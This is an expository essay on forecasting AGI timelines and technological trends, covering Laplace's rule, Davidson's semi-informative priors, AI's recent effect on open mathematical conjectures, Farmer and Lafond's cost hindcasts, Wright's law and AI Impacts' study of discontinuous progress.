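For such cases, Muehlhauser advises using several reference classes, weighting them by relevance, and then adjusting the result for anything important they miss. A visitor choosing a restaurant might combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and their own general liking for Asian food. But if the visitor has just eaten a fruit that makes sour things taste sweet for an hour, none of those guides will be much use, and knowing how the fruit works justifies overriding them.

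Combining several reference classes guards against relying entirely on one bad comparison, but the forecaster still has to choose the weights. If one class implies a 10% chance of AGI by 2040 and another implies 50%, weighting the first three times as heavily as the second produces 20%, and reversing the weights produces 40%. People choosing restaurants can learn from many meals which guides to trust, but people forecasting AGI would have to choose the weights by intuition. Kokotajlo argues that the research on forecasting tournaments does not support mixing inside and outside views in that way.

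### When an outside view is reliable

Hanson and Yudkowsky never agreed on how to forecast AI, but their arguments and the Edinburgh case suggest four conditions under which an outside view can be trusted. The most basic is having enough cases. Yudkowsky spoke of a dozen, while Flyvbjerg and Budzier recommend at least 20 to 30. If the true rate is 50%, the typical sampling error is 14 percentage points with a dozen independent cases and 10 points with 25.

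The cases must also resemble the new one in whatever drives the outcome, and a larger sample doesn't make up for a poor match. Flyvbjerg had data on 172 road projects and 46 rail projects, but the rail projects were the better guide to a tram's cost overrun. Roads exceeded their budgets by 20% on average and railways by 45%.

Past cases are useful only if the process that produced them has stayed much the same. Flyvbjerg found no improvement in the accuracy of transport cost forecasts over 70 years, so decades-old projects could still inform a new budget. Chip makers also had a long record, but it stopped being a guide to serial speed once heat became the main constraint.

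Finally, the forecaster should settle on the reference class before knowing what forecast it will give. The British government published its transport categories and uplifts in August 2004, so when Edinburgh's planners compared their tram with three roads, outsiders could see that they had departed from the standard class. Nobody had published a standard class for AGI when taw and Hanson chose theirs, and both could see what forecast their choice would give.

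## Base rates for something that has never happened

Most accounts date the start of AI research to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. By the end of 2020, researchers had worked for 64 years without building AGI, so a forecaster who divided successes by attempts would get a base rate of zero. The same calculation would have given zero for every other invention before it first worked. To get a usable figure, the forecaster has to start with some belief about how hard the task is, then decide how much 64 years of failure should change that belief.

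### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked on the reverse problem, an event that has happened every time. Suppose someone knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen on each of the last N days. Dividing successes by attempts makes tomorrow's sunrise certain, even if N is only three. Laplace instead assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising each day, and that at the outset every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After N sunrises, the probability of another one tomorrow is then

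(N + 1)/(N + 2),

which is 80% after three days and 99.9% after a thousand. It is as if the observer had seen one extra sunrise and one extra failure before starting to count.

With 64 years of failure in place of the sunrises, the chance of failing again next year is 65/66. The chance of failing for 16 more years, to the end of 2036, is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. Laplace's rule therefore gives about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

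*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) works through this calculation and rejects it. Anyone applying the rule at Dartmouth would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research almost never succeeds that fast. Because the rule's initial probabilities are much too high, its estimate is still too high after 64 failures.

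The answer also depends on how long the forecaster assumes each attempt lasts. Changing that length from one year to two lowers the chance of AGI in the first decade to 83%, and changing it to one month raises the chance to 99%.

People often use a version of Laplace's rule without noticing, when they guess that something will last about as long again as it already has. Davidson illustrates where this guess fails with a new building that has stood for a month. We shouldn't expect it to come down in another month, because most buildings last far longer.

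### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson, writing for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, counted software as AGI only if it also cost no more than a human doing the same tasks. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received a short bulletin each year on how many people were working on AI, how much computation they were using and whether they had built AGI yet. He asked what that person should have believed by 2021.

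Davidson kept Laplace's method but let the forecaster choose four inputs that Laplace had fixed. The most important is the first-trial probability, the chance that the first attempt succeeds, which Laplace's rule sets at one half.

Another is the number of "virtual successes", which controls how fast the forecaster loses hope. The name comes from the extra success that Laplace in effect added to the record. If p is the first-trial probability and v the number of virtual successes, then after n failures the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

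1/(1/p + n/v).

Someone who starts with an estimate of 1/100 and sees 50 failures will move to 1/150 with one virtual success, 1/105 with ten, and 1/600 with 0.1. Davidson thought the drop to 1/600 was an overreaction, since 50 failures in a row are not very surprising when the chance of success is 1 in 100. He also thought that a forecaster with ten virtual successes would update too little. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1, and mostly used 1.

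The forecaster also picks a date from which to count failures. Davidson mainly used 1956, but also considered 2000, around when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, and 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2% counting from 1956, 4.8% from 2000 and 0.2% from 5000 BC. In the last calculation, a year of Neolithic farming counts as much as a year of modern research. When Davidson instead weighted each year by its economic growth, the 0.2% rose to 2.7%.

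Finally, the forecaster has to say what counts as an attempt, or "trial". A trial can be a calendar year, as it has been so far, or a given increase in research effort or computation.

With one virtual success, the product of the yearly chances of failure simplifies just as it did for Laplace. The chance of success within k more years comes to

k/(1/p − 1 + n + k).

For n = 64 and k = 16, this gives:

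| First-trial probability | Yearly chance after 64 failures | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 9% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,064 | 1.5% |

The 64 years without AGI lower an optimist's estimate of the yearly chance of building it from 1/2 to 1/66, but they barely change the estimate of someone who started at 1/1,000. Davidson concluded that this record is not strong evidence against AGI arriving soon. A forecaster who gives AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036 must have thought from the beginning that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

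### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Nobody can observe the first-trial probability for AGI, so Davidson estimated it from four reference classes. The last column below gives the formula's result for each of his figures.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of a serious research field | At least 1/3,000; 1/300 if cautious; 1/50 if optimistic | 0.5%; 4%; 12% |
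| High-impact technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Below 9%, or below 4% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6% |

Davidson considered the first class the most informative, because building AGI is an explicit aim of an established field. He listed 11 past achievements of this kind, which took a median of 75 years. But the list leaves out projects that failed, and he chose his cautious figure of 1/300 partly to allow for them. That figure implies a 25% chance of success in the first century of work.

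Davidson used the second class to check for absurd results. If researchers are pursuing ten technologies that could transform society, and each has a high yearly chance of success, the method implies a new industrial revolution every few years. He expected fewer than one such technology every two decades, which set an upper limit on the yearly chance. The third class also gives only an upper limit, since AGI in particular can't be more likely than a transformative technology of any kind. He assumed two transformative technologies had occurred so far, and spread the chance over history in proportion to the pace of technological progress.

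The conjectures had the best data but were the least like AGI. Venn met the same difficulty with John Smith, because the people most like him had the fewest records. Davidson weighed the four classes by judgement and chose a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. He said someone else could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a popular summary, wrongly gives the first-trial probability as 4%, which is the chance of AGI by 2036 that follows from 1/300. A first-trial probability of 4% would give a 15% chance by 2036.

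### Counting researchers and computation

Calendar years are a crude way to count trials, because thousands of people now work on a problem that a handful worked on in 1956. In a second version of the model, Davidson counted each 1% rise in the total years of work ever done by AI researchers as one trial. He set the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, would get the same forecast as before. His preferred estimate for AI was 11% a year, which gives each calendar year about two and a half times as many trials as in an average field. With 159 past failures and 40 future attempts in the formula instead of 64 and 16, the chance by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%.

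In the third version, a trial was a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone had used to develop an AI system. Computation was getting cheaper and spending on it was rising, so many trials would occur before 2036. The number of trials depended on a further forecast of how much would be spent on computation for the most expensive system of 2036. Davidson's cautious assumption was $100 million, and his aggressive one was $100 billion.

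| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson's overall estimate of 8% by 2036 gives equal weight to the three kinds of trial and some weight to a start in 2000. His low estimate, 1%, uses a first-trial probability of 1/1,000 and leaves out computation. His high estimate, 18%, uses 1/100 and mostly counts from 2000. For 2100, his overall estimate is 20%, with a low of 5% and a high of 35%. He chose the weights by intuition and published a tool so readers could enter their own.

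### Objections to the model

Research is a continuous effort, not a series of separate attempts that each produce AGI or fail. Davidson accepted this, but argued that dividing the effort into trials is just a convenience. The size of the trials makes no difference if the first-trial probability shrinks with it. A forecaster who gives AGI a 10% chance in the first 20 years will get practically the same results from monthly trials as from yearly ones. This is a good answer about trial size, but it leaves open whether to define trials by years, researchers or computation, and that choice moves the central figure from 4% to 15%.

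Giving every trial the same underlying chance is also unrealistic, because later work builds on earlier work. AGI was surely more likely in 1970 than in 1957. Davidson therefore tried versions in which AGI requires several independent achievements, so the yearly chance starts near zero, climbs for some decades and then slowly declines. When he set each version to give about a 25% chance of AGI in the first 100 years, the chance by 2036 was 4.2% for one achievement, 5.4% for two and 6.9% for a hundred.

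The results are so close because none of these versions accounts for how many achievements are still missing. Suppose a forecaster knew that three remained and researchers had been failing at each of them since 1956. Laplace's rule, applied to each separately, gives a 0.8% chance that all three will be achieved by 2036, compared with 20% if only one remained. Knowing how many achievements remain could therefore matter more than any of the choices Davidson made within the model.

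Davidson deliberately left that knowledge out, and meant the result as a starting point for people to adjust using what they knew about AI. With calendar years and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the unadjusted chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% at the end of 2020 to 2.6% at the end of 2026 if nobody has built it by then. Oddly, the drop is the same whether AI has stood still in those six years or come within a month of success. He calculated that his own overall estimate would drop from 8% to 4.6% if there was no AGI by 2025.

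The basic model also implies that AGI will certainly arrive if people keep trying for long enough. Davidson dealt with this by putting some weight on AGI being impossible and increasing that weight with each failure. If the weight starts at 20% and the first-trial probability is 1/300, the weight reaches 23% by 2020, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 3.2%. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, the weight rises to 67%, because repeated failure is stronger evidence of impossibility if early success was expected. Davidson took this as another reason to avoid high first-trial probabilities. His central estimate includes a 10% weight on impossibility.

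Davidson argued that the same method need not make it seem likely that someone will soon find the philosopher's stone, because a forecaster would enter different numbers for alchemy: a lower first-trial probability, centuries of earlier failures, few active researchers and a high chance that the stone is impossible to make. The argument is fair, but it means that the forecast depends almost entirely on the forecaster's prior opinion of alchemy. Davidson conceded that such judgements may be too coarse to reflect a small change in the definition of AGI. He also suggested testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but he did not run the test, so there is no evidence that the method's forecasts are calibrated.

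### The base rate for mathematical conjectures

The base rate for mathematical conjectures, the class with the best data, has since gone out of date quickly. Davidson took the figure of 1/170 from Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, which the research group AI Impacts published in 2020. The group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was posed and, if it had been settled, when. To account for conjectures that were still open, it used a method that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The share of conjectures still open fell exponentially, with a half-life of 117 years, so an open conjecture had about a 0.6% chance of being settled in any given year.

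*On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) had reported a similar result. Mathematicians had settled 60 of the 144 conjectures in its Wikipedia sample, and a rate of about 1% a year fitted the data. Both studies probably missed many lesser conjectures that people solved quickly and then forgot.

An estimate in *New Scientist*, based on just 18 solved problems, gave P versus NP about a 50% chance of being settled by 2024. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. In response, Hisano and Sornette put the chance at 41%, which looks too high even on their assumptions. At 1% a year, the chance for the 12 years from 2012 to 2024 is about 11%. They seem to have included the years before 2012, when the problem had already stayed open, because 41% is the chance for all 53 years since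 the computer scientist Stephen Cook posed it in 1971. Trefethen (2026), in *Reflections on the Millennium Problems*, described it as still open in August 2026.

More usefully, they warned that the process behind the rate had changed, because the number of mathematicians had been growing along with the world's population. They judged the process too unstable, and the data too limited, for firm conclusions.

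In 2026 the process changed much faster than population growth could have changed it. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, examined all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the main online archive between 1 March and 20 August. The share whose authors reported using AI for substantive mathematical work, such as constructing a proof, rose from 1.4% in March to 14.1% in August. These papers dealt with 717 named open problems. Jin and colleagues used an AI model to sort the problems by what the authors wrote about them, without checking the mathematics. By the authors' accounts, 510 were fully resolved, with the conjecture proved in 329 cases and refuted in 181. Four of the best-known results came between May and July:

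| Conjecture | What it concerns | Posed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | Whether certain polynomial maps can always be reversed by another polynomial map | 1939 | Disproved |
| Unit distance | How many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart | 1946 | Disproved |
| Cycle double cover | Whether loops can cover every link of a suitable network exactly twice | 1973 | Proved |
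| Sum-product | Whether a set of numbers must have very many different sums or products | 1976 | Disproved |

At the historical rates, the 84 conjectures still open on Hisano and Sornette's list would have produced one result every one to two years.

The comparison is rough, because these four stand out from a much larger pool of open problems. The total of 510 is also a little inflated. Its oldest entry is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Trygve Nagell proved in 1948, and 36 of the 717 problems were less than a year old. More importantly, the total counts successes but not the problems on which AI failed. A new base rate would require a list drawn up before 2026 and a count of how many of its conjectures have been resolved.

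The nearest thing to that is First Proof, a project in which mathematicians gave AI systems research problems selected in advance. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the systems solved more than half of them. Jin and colleagues report that in a second batch of ten unpublished problems, expert referees accepted solutions to seven. These were not famous conjectures, so a 70% success rate can't simply replace the old rate of 0.6% a year, but the old rate seems very unlikely to still hold.

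Physics World reports that Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the model solved it with an approach nobody had tried. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for 60 years. Under Davidson's rule, those 60 years of failure would have lowered the yearly chance of a solution from 1/170 to 1/230. More historical data would not have helped, because all of it described people working without such systems.

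Someone who considered what computers might eventually do could have expected a change but not known when it would come. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers once predicted that within a century computers would prove theorems well enough for pure mathematics to be "completely revolutionized". He now says that GPT-5.6 Pro has twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on.

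A sudden change of this kind is hard to represent in Davidson's formula. A higher first-trial probability applies to the whole period since counting began, and the many early failures then lower the forecast sharply. Moving the start date to the year of the change removes those failures but leaves only one or two trials, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the first-trial probability the forecaster picks.

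## Extending a measured trend: how errors grow and how often trends break

Forecasters who extend a trend usually have more data than Davidson did. Once a product is on sale, it has a price every year, and a long run of prices shows how quickly and how unevenly it has been getting cheaper. Forecasters can also use these prices for a hindcast, in which they predict the later prices from the earlier ones alone and check the result. Davidson suggested this test for his own method but never ran it.

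Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran thousands of hindcasts of the costs of 53 technologies. They wanted a rule for estimating the likely size of a forecast's error, so that someone extending a trend by 20 years would know how much to trust the result.

### A random walk with drift

Moore extended his trend by drawing a line through the points. A line fitted in this way treats every departure from it as temporary. If a silicon shortage makes solar panels expensive this year, the line implies that next year's price will be back where it would have been anyway. Farmer and Lafond assume instead that the price resumes its usual decline from the new, higher level. If y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, then

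y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock whose typical size is K. A drift of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 10% a year. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift. Past shocks are never cancelled, so the error in a forecast 20 years ahead includes the sum of 20 shocks. On average, this model gave more accurate forecasts than a fitted line, especially over short periods.

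To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond average the last m yearly changes to estimate the drift, then continue at that rate from the latest price for τ years. They estimate K from the same m changes. The expected squared error, in units of the estimated yearly variance K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks. Each year's shock adds the same amount to the expected squared error, so ten years add ten times as much as one. This error would remain even if the forecaster knew the true drift exactly.

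The τ²/m term comes from getting the drift slightly wrong. An average of m changes has an expected squared error of 1/m, and the forecaster repeats that error in each of the τ years, which multiplies the squared error by τ². This term is small at first, but it exceeds the error from the shocks once the forecast covers more years than the record.

The fraction in front accounts for K being an estimate too. If the last few years happened to be calm, K will be too small, and later errors will be large relative to it. The fraction equals 2 with five past changes and only 1.07 with 33.

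Taking the square root gives the typical error in the logarithm of cost, as a multiple of K:

| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 5.9 |

### The hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, chosen mainly because data were available. Most came from a Santa Fe Institute database, and they ranged from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer, milk and several dozen industrial chemicals. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, which excluded crude oil and nuclear power. For every possible starting year in each technology's record, they estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes and forecast the cost in every later year. This produced 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for no more than 20 years ahead. Five changes is a very short history, but a longer one would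 have left fewer forecasts to check.

The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but they were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond concluded that shocks tend to come in runs, so that a year of unexpectedly high costs often leads to another. They therefore let a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + v(t) + θv(t − 1).

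With θ set at 0.63, the expected errors matched the observed ones well at almost every horizon up to 20 years. Some of the correlation may come from the data rather than the technologies, because taking yearly averages of a randomly moving price makes successive yearly changes correlated.

Farmer and Lafond chose the θ value of 0.63 to make the errors fit, so the match is less impressive than it sounds. When they measured θ directly in the individual series, the average was about 0.25, which they tested and rejected as too low to explain the errors. Something else may have made the forecasts worse, such as changes in the rate of improvement, which the model leaves out. Still, the single value of 0.63 fitted more than 6,000 forecasts at 20 horizons, so it is a useful guide to the size of errors.

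The choice of technologies also relied on hindsight. Farmer and Lafond kept those whose costs fell over the whole record, including the years they then tested forecasts on. A forecaster in 1960 could not have excluded the technologies that were about to stop improving, so real forecasts would probably have had larger errors.

Forecast errors fell steadily as the history used grew from 4 past changes to 16, which suggests that old rates of improvement stayed relevant. More than about 11 years ahead, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, although few records were long enough to test this.

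The technologies that improved fastest were also the hardest to predict, as these examples show. A shock factor of 1.27 means the cost could easily end the year 27% above the expected level, or below it by the same factor.

| Technology | Years of data | Average yearly fall in cost | Typical yearly shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | 79 | 2% | Factor of 1.02 |
| Solar panels | 34 | 10% | Factor of 1.16 |
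| Transistors | 38 | 39% | Factor of 1.27 |
| Hard disks | 20 | 44% | Factor of 1.38 |
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 57% | Factor of 2.3 |

Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this pattern. They suggested that investors may accept more risk in return for faster progress, or that fast progress may amplify fluctuations. Either way, forecasts are less precise for technologies that change faster.

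### The solar forecast of 2013

In 1956, enough solar cells to generate one watt in full sunlight cost $256, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013, a watt of solar panels cost $0.82, down by a factor of about 2,330. Farmer and Lafond used the 33 yearly changes up to 2013 to forecast the price to 2030. They estimated a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15, and kept θ at 0.63.

The central forecast for τ years after 2013 is 0.82 × e^(−0.10τ) dollars. With correlated shocks, the variance of its logarithm is

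K²/(1 + θ²) × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ].

For 2026, 13 years ahead, the central forecast is $0.22 per watt, with a typical error of a factor of about 2.4 in either direction (0.86 in natural log units). There is therefore about a two in three chance that the price would be between $0.09 and $0.53, and the 95% range is $0.04 to $1.25. For 2030, the central forecast is $0.15, with a 5% chance that panels would cost more than in 2013.

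Prices have fallen faster than the central forecast. Chinese panels for export cost $0.088 per watt in November 2025, according to pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar cell prices extend four-week slide as rebate concerns ease* (2025). By January 2026 they cost $0.115. pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* (2026) links the rise to the end of export tax rebates and higher solar cell prices. In July they cost $0.109, according to pv magazine's *Chinese TOPCon module prices fall as high-efficiency supply adds pressure* (2026).

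These are current dollars, and American prices in general have risen by roughly 40% since 2013, so the July price is worth about $0.08 in 2013 money, around a third of the central forecast. Under the model, a price that low or lower had about a one-in-nine chance. American buyers have paid far more, $0.28 per watt according to PV Tech's *US solar module prices stabilise at US$0.28/W in November*. That is about $0.20 in 2013 money, close to the central forecast. Farmer and Lafond took their price series from market research firms, and neither of these prices matches that series exactly.

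Panels kept getting cheaper, as forecast, and both prices fall inside the 95% range. But the top of that range is about 30 times the bottom, so a price could easily fall inside it.

The trend may now be slowing. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* describes panel prices as fairly stable from 2025 to early 2026, after a steep drop since 2022. Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026), in *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, expect the cost of solar power, including installation and financing as well as panels, to keep falling until 2035, but less steeply than before. A random walk with drift cannot represent a maturing technology, so its forecast would continue at the average past rate.

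### Nuclear power and the experts

Nuclear and solar power started at about the same time. The first commercial nuclear power station opened in 1956, and the Vanguard I satellite carried solar cells into orbit in 1958. Since then, solar panels have become thousands of times cheaper, while the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States has roughly doubled or tripled. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no lasting trend.

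In the late 1950s, there were almost no prices to extend for either of the two technologies, and knowing that both were new was little help in predicting which would get cheaper. Later forecasters had a price record but often expected costs to turn out better than the record. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Assuming that costs would stay level might have been more accurate. However, Farmer and Lafond left nuclear power out of their hindcasts because it wasn't improving, so their results don't show how well the method forecasts rising costs.

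Farmer and Lafond briefly compared their model with expert forecasts of solar costs. In a 2012 survey, individual experts gave narrower ranges than the model did, but they were forecasting the cost of solar electricity, which depends on land, installation and sunshine as well as panel prices. In a 2008 survey, experts' estimates of the chance that panels would cost less than $0.30 per watt by 2030 were broadly similar to the model's estimate of about 75%. Chinese export prices are already well below $0.30 per watt. These comparisons are too few to show whether experts or trends forecast better, and Farmer and Lafond recommended using both.

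Farmer and Lafond were less successful when they extended the growth of solar energy itself. On the past trend, solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. An optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency had solar panels supplying only 16% of electricity, which is just part of total energy, by 2050. In late 2026 solar still supplies far less than 20% of the world's energy, so the extrapolation looks certain to fail, although the agency's scenario may also prove too cautious. They had warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from exponential growth.

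### Wright's law

A trend in time leaves out the work that brings costs down. In 1936 Theodore Wright, studying the manufacture of aeroplanes, found that the cost of each plane fell by a constant percentage every time the total number ever built doubled. Wright's law, also called the experience curve, can be written as

cost = C × X^(−b),

where X is cumulative production and C and b are constants. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, a product that costs $100 after the first 1,000 units will cost about $80 after 2,000 and $64 after 4,000.

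*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested Wright's law with hindcasts on 51 products and technologies. The law predicted costs about as well as extending the cost trend over time, because cumulative production usually grows at a fairly steady percentage rate. If cumulative production grows by 40% a year and the law's exponent b is 0.32, costs fall by about 10% a year, and the two methods give the same forecast. When production grows steadily, costs that simply fell with time would also fit Wright's law closely. This applies to solar power, which Our World in Data (2024) calls a perfect example of the law.

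When testing the experience curve, Lafond and colleagues also used the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would have to predict. But forecasters can use the curve, unlike a trend in time, to estimate what would happen if a government doubled its orders for solar panels. Wright's law implies that panels would get cheaper sooner. This prediction is reliable only if production causes the fall in cost. Cheaper panels also sell better, so falling costs may cause some of the growth in production. Where production has always grown steadily, forecasters can't separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. Years in which production surged or stalled are more informative, because forecasters can see whether costs followed.

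### How AI Impacts measured breaks

The trends for some of the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied changed during the period their data cover, and their error estimates include the resulting forecast errors. They concluded that such breaks were not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasts of cost. AI Impacts looked for the largest breaks it could find, on many measures besides cost. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes the results for 38 trends, or 37 by another of the group's counts.

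A discontinuity is a jump worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later it reaches 800, a gain of 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) subtracts the five years that passed and counts this as a discontinuity of 95 years. If the record had instead stood still for a century and then caught up with its old trend all at once, it would not count as a discontinuity.

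A researcher then judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point lay outside any reasonable continuation of it. Ten events passed this check with a jump of at least 100 years, and five more passed with a jump of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the best guess at the trend, but the trends themselves were too unclear for this to be surprising. The ten largest clear cases were:

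| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude reached | 227 |
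| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing with a military load | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing with a military load | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Nuclear weapons show how the measure works. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. That is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The bomb of 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a gain of another 11 doublings, which would have taken more than 5,500 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and gets about 7,000 years. Other reasonable readings of the earlier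 trend still give more than 3,000.

Other results depend heavily on which curve the forecaster extends. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace had no full record of large ships, so the comparison used British warships, whose growth in size had been accelerating. An exponential curve puts the *Great Eastern* about 400 years ahead of the trend. A hyperbolic curve, on which the growth rate keeps rising, fits the warships better and puts the ship only 11 to 13 years ahead. But that curve also implied infinitely large ships soon afterwards, and it seems that nobody built a ship bigger than the *Great Eastern* for about 40 years.

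### What happens before and after a jump

Several jumps occurred when gradual progress reached a necessary threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, but it could travel only a few hundred feet. Planes then improved in both speed and range, and by the time they could fly the 1,600 miles across the Atlantic, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the liners. The record speed for crossing the ocean jumped by the equivalent of centuries of progress at the earlier rate, even though aircraft had been improving for 16 years.

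Missiles followed the same pattern. A missile that coasts most of the way must be extremely fast to cross an ocean, so the first one with enough range was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace argues that someone could have predicted this by following rocket speeds, though not by following only the fastest way to deliver a bomb across the Atlantic.

After a jump, progress often continued at a new rate. The highest temperature at which any known material could superconduct rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace found sharp changes of pace in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should hesitate to assume that growth will return to its old rate.

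### How often trends break

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one clear jump of 100 years or more. The share among all technologies is probably lower, because AI Impacts looked specifically for trends with jumps. It asked people online for examples of sudden progress, offered a bounty for them and searched for images of graphs with abrupt turns (AI Impacts, 2019). AI Impacts treats the 32% as only a rough upper limit, because it studied some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

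On average, each trend had such a jump about once in a thousand years. At that rate, the chance of one during a 20-year forecast is about 2%. But most of the discontinuities happened after 1800, so an average that includes ancient history may be too low for modern technology. Although rare, the jumps contributed 14% of the total improvement in an average trend.

Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, tried to reduce the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of the history of technology, whose editors had not been looking for sudden progress. He read about each technology and judged that 19 had seen a discontinuity, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He rated 12 of the jumps as big, or 24% of the 50 technologies. He then guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which left four, or 8%, and he rounded this to about 10%.

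For technologies that have a large jump, Sempere estimated a yearly chance of about 1%. Multiplying this by his estimate of the share of technologies that have one gives about 0.1% a year for a technology in general, the same as AI Impacts' average. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sempere relied on quick personal judgements and guessed how many of his cases would survive a closer look. AI Impacts had studied eight of the same technologies and confirmed large jumps in three. Wikipedia's list is also biased, since inventions that changed little are less likely to appear on it. Sempere added that his estimates might apply only as long as humans do the research.

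These rates matter to anyone using Farmer and Lafond's formula because it gives very large jumps almost no chance. For solar panels, a one-year change as large as the leap from TNT to the atomic bomb would be more than 50 times the typical shock. Farmer and Lafond found few signs that extreme shocks were more common than their model assumed, but they studied the costs of products that were already improving. Someone forecasting a different measure should add a separate probability of a break, though AI Impacts and Sempere give only a rough idea of how large it should be.

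### Costs and abilities

Whether a technology has jumped also depends on what people choose to measure. The first atomic bombs were thousands of times as powerful as TNT per kilogram, but there is no sign of a sudden gain in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that each bomb cost about $16,800 to produce for every ton of TNT it could replace, in 2014 dollars, or $111,000 including development. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton. The comparison is rough, because the nuclear figures cover whole bombs and the TNT figure covers only the explosive.

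AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests a reason. People search hardest for improvements in whatever they care about most, and they usually find many small ones, so progress on those measures tends to be smooth. The 38 trends give this some support. Measures of particular product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. But a smooth measure isn't always the important one. The damage a single aircraft can do to a city doesn't depend on whether its bomb was good value for money.

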